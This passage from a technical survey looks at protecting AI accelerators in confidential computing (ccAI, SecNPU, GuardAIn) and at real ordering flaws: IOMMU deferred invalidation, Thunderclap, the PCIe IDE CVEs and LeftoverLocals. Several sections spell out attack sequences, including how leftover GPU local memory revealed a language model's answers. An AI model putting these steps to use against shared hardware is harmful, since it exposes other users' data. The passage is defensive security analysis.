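NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have hardware for encrypting traffic between GPUs, which makes the slowdown much smaller. In the B200 benchmark, the 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5 per cent of its speed on four GPUs when generating long answers, and about twice that on eight. The four GPUs also delivered 94 per cent of the throughput of eight. The benchmark paper therefore recommends splitting layers across no more GPUs than the model requires. Where possible, it recommends dividing the work by request instead, or by expert in models made up of many specialised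 parts.

### Where the protected path ends in ccAI

Many accelerators already in data centres cannot decrypt incoming data at all. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ccAI*, protect them with a separate security controller between the accelerator and the host's PCIe bus. A batch of data takes this route:

1. Software in a confidential VM encrypts the batch and places it in a bounce buffer.
2. The controller fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, checks its tag and decrypts it.
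3. The controller sends the plaintext to the accelerator over a short internal PCIe connection.
4. The accelerator computes and sends its results back to the controller, which encrypts them for the VM.
5. When the job ends, the controller triggers a reset to clear the accelerator.

In ccAI, encryption ends at the controller, one connection before the accelerator. Anyone who could tap that connection would see the plaintext, so the design seals the controller and accelerator in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. The controller's security module records the sensor readings, which a remote user can check during attestation. The ccAI paper does not report any tests of these sensors against physical tampering.

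The data owner also depends on the controller for evidence about the accelerator. An accelerator with a built-in identity can help prove that it is genuine. For accelerators without one, Wang and colleagues suggest software-based attestation or a direct connection between the accelerator and the security module.

The controller does not treat all traffic alike. It sorts PCIe packets into four groups:

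| Packets | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Requests from unauthorised software or devices | Blocks them |
| User data, model parameters and results | Encrypts or decrypts them and checks for changes |
| Generic model code and non-secret register writes | Checks for changes but leaves the contents readable |
| Interrupts and reads of non-sensitive information | Passes them through |

The design protects register writes as well as the batch, in that an attacker on the PCIe bus cannot change a write without being detected. But the attacker can still read some of the commands. The designers chose not to encrypt the whole link because most existing accelerators have no hardware to decrypt the traffic and the software that drives them is often closed-source.

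The ccAI prototype worked with five accelerators from NVIDIA, Tenstorrent and Enflame without changes to their drivers. On an NVIDIA A100 running a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it increased the time to produce a complete answer by 0.05 to 5.67 per cent. Each controller serves one accelerator, so the tests did not cover links between chips. ccAI still depends on the processor's TEE because the confidential VM has access to the plaintext.

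### Encrypting the accelerator's memory with SecNPU

The sealed chassis also has to protect any memory chips outside the accelerator's package. In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues propose encrypting that memory instead. They trust the host's processor and the NPU, but not the memory chips, the bus between them or the operating system.

For each block that it writes to memory, the NPU uses a secret key K, the block's address A and a counter V that goes up with each write:

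pad = AES(K, A ‖ V)

ciphertext = plaintext ⊕ pad

tag = MAC(K, ciphertext ‖ A ‖ V)

If an attacker swaps two blocks, their addresses no longer match their tags. If the attacker restores an old block, its counter is out of date.

An NPU would normally have to compute new tags after every transfer from the host, because its blocks are 512 bytes or more, at least eight times the size of the processor's, and the same data has different addresses on each side. SecNPU avoids this by keeping a table of the data's original addresses and having the processor combine eight small tags into one, so the processor's tags remain valid in the NPU's memory.

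In simulations with language models of 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, SecNPU slowed inference by 13.3 per cent compared with no protection. Two earlier approaches that relied on the processor for memory checks slowed it by 38.0 and 70.9 per cent. The new circuits increased the chip's area by 1.63 per cent and its power use by 6.6 per cent. The simulated NPU resembled Google's first TPU, with a listed memory bandwidth of only 20 GB per second. A modern data-centre accelerator reads memory far faster, so its encryption engines would have to be much faster too.

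SecNPU also shortens start-up by transferring the tags while the NPU processes the prompt. The NPU checks them only after that stage, so it computes the first token of the answer from unverified data. Peng and colleagues do not say whether the NPU withholds that token until the checks pass. If it doesn't, an attacker who altered the encrypted weights could change the first token before the NPU detected the tampering.

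## Ordering failures found in real systems

Few outsiders have tested the protected accelerators described so far. The best-documented ordering failures come from related technology: IOMMUs in ordinary computers, the PCIe encryption that TDISP relies on, and GPUs running without a confidential mode.

### Access revoked late

An IOMMU caches recent translations, so to take memory away from a device, the operating system must remove the entry from the table and the IOMMU must discard its cached copy. The table has to change first, because otherwise a device still using the address could make the IOMMU load the old translation again.

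*IOMMU Deferred Invalidation Vulnerability* (Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, 2024) explains that Linux often postpones the second change because discarding a cached translation takes several thousand processor cycles. Linux instead collects these requests and clears the whole cache every 10 milliseconds or every 256 requests, whichever comes first. A stale translation can therefore last up to 10 milliseconds, or less on a system busy enough to reach 256 requests sooner.

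| Step | Intended order | Order with postponed clearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operating system removes the table entry | The operating system removes the table entry |
| 2 | The IOMMU discards the cached translation | The operating system frees the memory |
| 3 | The operating system frees the memory | A second device receives the memory and puts data there |
| 4 | A second device receives the memory and puts data there | The first device reads that data through the cached translation |
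| 5 | | The IOMMU discards the cached translation |

Rajapaksha and colleagues demonstrated the leak on an emulated computer running Linux 6.4, with a malicious network card and a normal disk. They filled the disk with a recognisable value and had the card retry addresses it had previously used legitimately. The card repeatedly received the disk's data.

Some of those leaks had a different cause. An IOMMU controls access in 4 KB pages, and a network packet's buffer is often smaller, so the card's buffer and the disk's buffer could share a page. Clearing the cache sooner would not prevent that. The emulation also gives little indication of how often the timing would allow a leak on real hardware.

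### Thunderclap and the device that never finished

In *Thunderclap* (2019), Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues classed such delays as "temporal" vulnerabilities, in which memory stays open to a device for longer than necessary. They built a device that behaved like an ordinary Ethernet card but could make extra memory requests, and tested it against several operating systems.

Linux closes a network buffer to the card once the card reports that it has finished with the buffer. In the attack on Linux, the malicious card never sent that report, so Linux left the buffer open. As Linux reused the rest of the memory page, the card could read traffic between local programs and unencrypted data from a virtual private network (VPN). This attack did not depend on cached translations.

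Here the untrusted party decided when its own access would end. In GuardAIn, the untrusted host also triggers the lock, by sending the execute command, but it gains nothing by withholding that command because the data is still encrypted.

The macOS result is closer to the problem that accelerators face. macOS kept its network buffers open to every device at all times and decrypted VPN traffic in place. The device that Markettos and colleagues plugged in read plaintext from a VPN connection that was using the computer's own network port. The safe order would have been to close the buffer to devices and then decrypt.

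Apple's fix in macOS 10.12.4 addressed a related attack in which the device took control of the computer by changing code pointers stored in the same buffers. Apple encrypted the pointers, which does not by itself hide the traffic, and moved some settings out of the device's reach. Markettos and colleagues suggest that Apple considered restructuring its network software too invasive.

### Defaults, fixes and what they cost

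In the 2019 survey, only macOS turned on IOMMU protection by default. Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and FreeBSD supported it but left it off, and most versions of Windows did not use it. Microsoft had announced protection against Thunderbolt devices in 2018 for computers that shipped with Windows 10 version 1803 or later. Older computers needed a firmware update from their manufacturer.

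Linux later added bounce buffers for untrusted devices, so that a device's data doesn't share a page with anything else. Watson (2025), one of the Thunderclap researchers, said in a lecture that the work had also led to changes in the USB 4 specification.

Even with the IOMMU on, Linux can clear the cache at different times, depending on the mode. Strict mode clears each translation as soon as the driver gives up the memory, while the deferred mode described above clears it later. Rajapaksha and colleagues describe deferral as the method Linux has adopted to avoid the loss of speed.

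A 200-gigabit network connection moves 25 GB per second, or about 6.1 million pages of 4 KB. If each page needs its own request and each request takes 3,000 cycles on a 3 GHz processor, clearing the pages from one second of traffic takes about six seconds. Real drivers can reuse buffers or handle several pages together, but the gap between clearing time and traffic time is large.

GPUs strain the cache in another way. Markettos and colleagues recorded which host addresses different devices used and found that a GPU accessed many small blocks scattered across memory, whereas a network card kept reusing a few areas. They cite an IOMMU cache with only 64 entries. Pages of 2 MB or 1 GB would need fewer entries, though a program's data may not fit neatly into them.

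Rajapaksha and colleagues propose a lower-overhead fix that needs a small hardware change. Each cached translation gets an extra bit, which the operating system can switch to make the entry unusable at once, leaving the slow clearing for later. In emulation, this gave 12.7 per cent higher throughput than strict mode. Another approach keeps a fixed set of buffers permanently open and copies data in and out of them. No access needs to be revoked, but the copying uses processor time and memory.

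### What a late revocation would mean for GuardAIn

Both studies are about protecting the host from a device, whereas GuardAIn's SMMU keeps the host out of the device's memory. It uses the same kind of cache, but Dhar and colleagues do not describe clearing it before the memory manager acknowledges the lock. The manager runs on Linux, so it is fair to ask whether it follows Linux's policy for ordinary devices, though it may not.

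During a 10-millisecond delay, a host with a working cached translation could read the prompt for most or all of the query, because decryption and computation together take only several milliseconds. The weights would be less exposed. Locking a large model in small pages means removing millions of entries, and a limit of 256 requests would force the SMMU to clear its cache thousands of times before the locking finished, so only the last few pages would remain at risk.

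Linux's reason for deferring hardly applies to an accelerator. A network card may release millions of buffers a second, but GuardAIn locks memory once per query. The memory manager could remove all the entries, clear the cache once, wait for the SMMU to confirm and then send its acknowledgement. This would take several thousand cycles, which would probably add a few microseconds.

### Old packets accepted as new

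On 9 December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University disclosed three flaws in the specification for IDE, PCIe's link encryption. Its notice, *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), credits Intel employees Arie Aharon, Makaram Raghunandan, Scott Constable and Shalini Sharma.

The flaws let an attacker who can delay packets get the receiver to accept a genuine packet at the wrong time, without breaking the encryption. The receiver can use IDE's counters to detect a missing or repeated packet within one class of traffic, but the counters do not record a packet's age. If nothing later in the same class has arrived, a delayed packet still has the number the receiver expects.

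**Reordering (CVE-2025-9612).** PCIe does not normally let a read overtake an earlier write, so software can send a read after a write and treat the reply as confirmation that the write has arrived. For example, a confidential VM might update data on a GPU and then use a read to check that the update is in place.

| Step | Intended order | Order after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The VM sends the write, then the read | The VM sends the write, then the read |
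| 2 | The write reaches the GPU | The read reaches the GPU first |
| 3 | The read reaches the GPU, and the GPU replies | The GPU replies, and the VM concludes that the update is in place |
| 4 | The GPU computes on the new data | The GPU computes on the old data |

Both packets pass their own checks because reads and writes have separate counters. IDE's check for overtaking should catch the attack, but it has a limitation that lets reads bypass writes in certain circumstances, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*.

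**Tag reuse after a timeout (CVE-2025-9613).** The tag here is the one that matches a reply to its read request, not the AES-GCM tag. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU119816 Insufficient technical documentation in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification* gives the sequence of events, which looks like this with an example tag:

1. A device sends a read with tag 5, and the reply is delayed.
2. The device stops waiting and makes tag 5 available again.
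3. It sends a different read with tag 5.
4. The first reply arrives, and the device accepts it as the answer to the second read.

Tag 5 should stay out of use until the reply to the first read can no longer arrive. If a second read from a different VM reuses the tag sooner, one VM can receive the other's data. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describes this as delivery to the wrong security context.

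Intel's 2023 guide for device makers had addressed part of the problem, but it allowed waiting for old replies to end after a timeout. The flaw shows that this is not enough, because a reply may still be in transit when the timeout expires.

**A change of owner without a flush (CVE-2025-9614).** The third flaw arises when a device moves from one confidential VM to another:

1. A GPU working for VM A sends a write to host memory, and the write is delayed.
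2. VM A releases the GPU.
3. The host assigns the GPU to VM B, without a complete flush of the old traffic or a proper change of keys.
4. The delayed write arrives, and the processor treats it as part of VM B's session.

The safe order is to flush and change the key between steps 2 and 3. TDISP already requires a device to complete or discard its traffic when it stops. But PCIe memory writes get no reply, so the GPU has no direct confirmation that a write has reached memory. A common way to check is to send a read after the write, but the reordering flaw makes that check less reliable.

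New keys alone may not be enough either. They would make the receiver reject an old packet that was still encrypted, but not one that the receiving port had already decrypted and queued. This is probably why the published descriptions mention both flushing and changing keys.

### Why the severity scores differ

In its advisory, Intel (2025) rates all three flaws low on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Each scores 1.8 under version 4.0 and 3.0 under version 3.1. AMD also lists 1.8 for each. Other databases give two of the flaws higher scores under version 3. Tenable's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) lists 5.1 for the reordering flaw, and *CVE-2025-9613* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 6.5 for tag reuse.

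For the reordering flaw, the disagreement is entirely about how hard the attack is. Both scores assume local access and a low impact on secrecy and integrity. Intel assumes a complex attack by someone with high privileges, while the score that Tenable lists assumes a simple attack that needs no privileges. Version 3.1 adds a number for impact to one for ease of attack and rounds up:

Intel: 2.51 + 0.46 = 2.97, which rounds up to 3.0

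Tenable: 2.51 + 2.52 = 5.03, which rounds up to 5.1

Changing "local" to "network" in the second calculation gives 6.5, the score for tag reuse. Other combinations also give 6.5, and a network attack would be an odd assumption for a PCIe link.

Intel's view of the difficulty seems more realistic, because an attacker has to control the timing of individual packets. SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities* also attributes the low rating to the need for physical or low-level access. But CVSS lowers a flaw's score when an attacker needs high privileges, and in confidential computing the attacker may be the cloud operator, who already has them. A low score is therefore less reassuring for a data owner who distrusts the operator than for a company running its own servers. In its notice, quoted by The Hacker News, PCI-SIG warns of "an adversary that can breach isolation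 between trusted execution environments".

### Affected products and the state of the fixes

Intel lists its Xeon 6 processors with performance cores as affected, along with the related Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B chips. AMD says its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors may be affected. Of the 25 organisations in CERT/CC's notice, NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight reported that they were not affected. The status of the other 19, including Arm, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, was unknown.

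NVIDIA did not publish a reason with its answer. Its GPUs still used bounce buffers at the time, so their protection did not depend on IDE.

The remedies differ because the flaws have different sources. CERT/CC describes all three as flaws in IDE, but Intel attributes only the reordering flaw to IDE and the other two to gaps in TDISP.

| Flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Reordering | A change to the specification, which Intel calls IDE Escort |
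| Tag reuse after a timeout | New guidance for implementing TDISP |
| Change of owner without a flush | New guidance for implementing TDISP, with further protection expected in version 2.1 of Intel's TDX module |

At disclosure, PCI-SIG had issued the specification change as a draft called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement". (A TLP, or transaction layer packet, is the ordinary PCIe packet.) The draft amends version 7.0 of the PCIe specification, and PCI-SIG planned to include it in versions 6.5 and 7.1. Makers of PCIe 5 hardware can also adopt it. CERT/CC advised users to install firmware updates from their suppliers and warned that operating systems and applications may not notice an attack because IDE works below them.

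There is little public information about fixes in 2026. In its December 2025 notice, AMD said it was waiting for more details from PCI-SIG. NVD's *CVE-2025-9613 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, was last updated on 17 June 2026. Its two references are labelled "vendor advisory" and "product", and neither is labelled as a patch.

Intel expected version 2.1 of the TDX module to bring the first production release of TDX Connect, its version of direct device access. The flaws were therefore found before TDX Connect was in normal use, which limited the harm they could do and gave designers a chance to correct the hardware before many customers relied on it.

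None of these notices quantifies the effect on performance. Flushing traffic when a device changes owner should have little effect because it happens rarely. Holding back a tag after a timeout should also have little effect, unless timeouts are frequent enough to use up the available tags. The reordering check applies to normal traffic, so it is the most likely of the three to affect speed or require new circuits.

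### Memory released before the wipe

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw that let one program on a GPU read data left behind by another. The company's *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes the leak in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and reports that Google had found it in some GPUs from Imagination.

The data was in local memory, a small, fast store inside each of the GPU's compute units. Programs use it for values they need repeatedly, such as pieces of the matrices in a language model. On the affected GPUs, nothing reliably cleared local memory between programs. To read the leftover data, an attacker needed only permission to run programs on the same GPU.

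The open-source Mesa drivers for AMD GPUs tried to clear leftover data by running a wipe after each program, but the wipe was a separate program in the GPU's queue, so other programs could run before it.

| Step | Intended order | Possible order with a separate wipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The victim's program finishes | The victim's program finishes |
| 2 | The wipe clears local memory | The attacker's program runs and copies what is there |
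| 3 | The attacker's program runs and finds nothing | The wipe clears local memory |

Trail of Bits concludes that the wipe has to happen right after the computation, before any other program can run. *Tessera*'s hardware wipe for NPUs works this way.

### What leaked from a language model

Trail of Bits tested the leak on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a 7-billion-parameter language model. The GPU has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total, and an attacker could recover that much each time the GPU ran a program. The model had about 33 layers, so this added up to about 181 MB per query.

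Most of the leaked data was fragments of weights and intermediate values, far too little to rebuild the whole model. But they were enough to identify which openly available model the victim was using, and the attacker could then download its weights. The values entering the model's last layer were only about 4 KB and fitted entirely in local memory. With those values and the public weights, the attacker could repeat the last layer's calculation and recover the model's answer.

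The recovered text had some repeated, missing and wrong words, but a reader could still follow the conversation. The researchers had made the test somewhat easier by replacing a routine in llama.cpp, the software that ran the model. The original routine stored its values differently, and they say attacking it would have been possible but more complicated. The recovery also relied on the model being public. A company's secret model would leak fragments of its weights in the same way, but an attacker could not download the rest.

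The attack also requires the two programs to share a GPU. Trail of Bits thought large cloud providers were unlikely to allow this, though it could not confirm how they divide their GPUs. It did observe the leak between users of a shared Linux server and between software containers.

### How the vendors responded

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC in September 2023 and gave vendors 125 days before publication. It tested 11 devices from seven vendors.

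| Vendor | Finding | Response by January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leaked | Still investigating |
| Apple | Leaked | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leaked | A firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak in the device tested, but Google found one in others | A fix in its December 2023 driver kit |
| NVIDIA | No leak observed | Stated that its devices were not affected |
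| Arm | No leak confirmed | Stated that its devices were not affected |
| Intel | No leak observed | No response |

Academics had already found that NVIDIA's GPUs leaked data from memory, including local memory, between programs. Trail of Bits suggests that this research may have prompted NVIDIA to fix the problem.

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's fix, a new operating mode that stops programs from running side by side and clears leftover data between them. AMD began releasing it in May 2024. In June 2025, the MI210, a data-centre accelerator, received the firmware it needed to separate virtual machines. For some consumer cards, AMD was aiming for October 2025, 21 months after the disclosure.

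The mode is off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on. AMD expects it to slow down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once, in proportion to the number of programs. It expects the clearing itself to slow them less, but gives no figures for either effect. A data owner renting an AMD GPU therefore needs to know which mode the GPU is in as well as which driver it has.

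Updates also reached users unevenly. *CVE-2023-4969*, a page on the flaw from the Linux distribution Debian, lists the firmware package as fixed in Debian's newest release and vulnerable in the previous two. Debian's developers judged the flaw a minor issue for one of those older releases.

Programmers can protect their own code by overwriting local memory with zeros before each GPU program ends. But a compiler may delete the instructions that write the zeros because nothing in the program uses them. Much of the code is also in libraries that the programmer did not write and cannot easily change.

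LeftoverLocals let one program read data that another had left behind on the same GPU, and it did not require a hostile host. It also matters for designs that treat the host as untrusted, because a host that can run its own program on the accelerator after a protected job could collect leftover data the same way. Clearing only the accelerator's main memory would not prevent this. The scrub has to include the small memories next to the processors, as Graphcore's does by clearing every tile.

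### What to check before the next step

Each of these systems treated an early signal as proof that a step was complete. A safe design has to wait for stronger evidence:

| Before this step | Insufficient evidence | What the chip or processor must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting data or reusing memory | The mapping is gone from the table | Cached copies of the mapping are gone too, and no transfer is still using it |
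| Changing keys or assigning a device to a new VM | The device has stopped, or a timeout has passed | Old packets have either arrived or can no longer be accepted |
| Releasing memory to another program or to the host | A wipe is in the queue | The wipe has finished, and no other program could run before it |

Graphcore's normal exit drains traffic and scrubs memory before the host regains access, while GuardAIn's acknowledgement is only as reliable as the condition that triggers the memory manager to send it.
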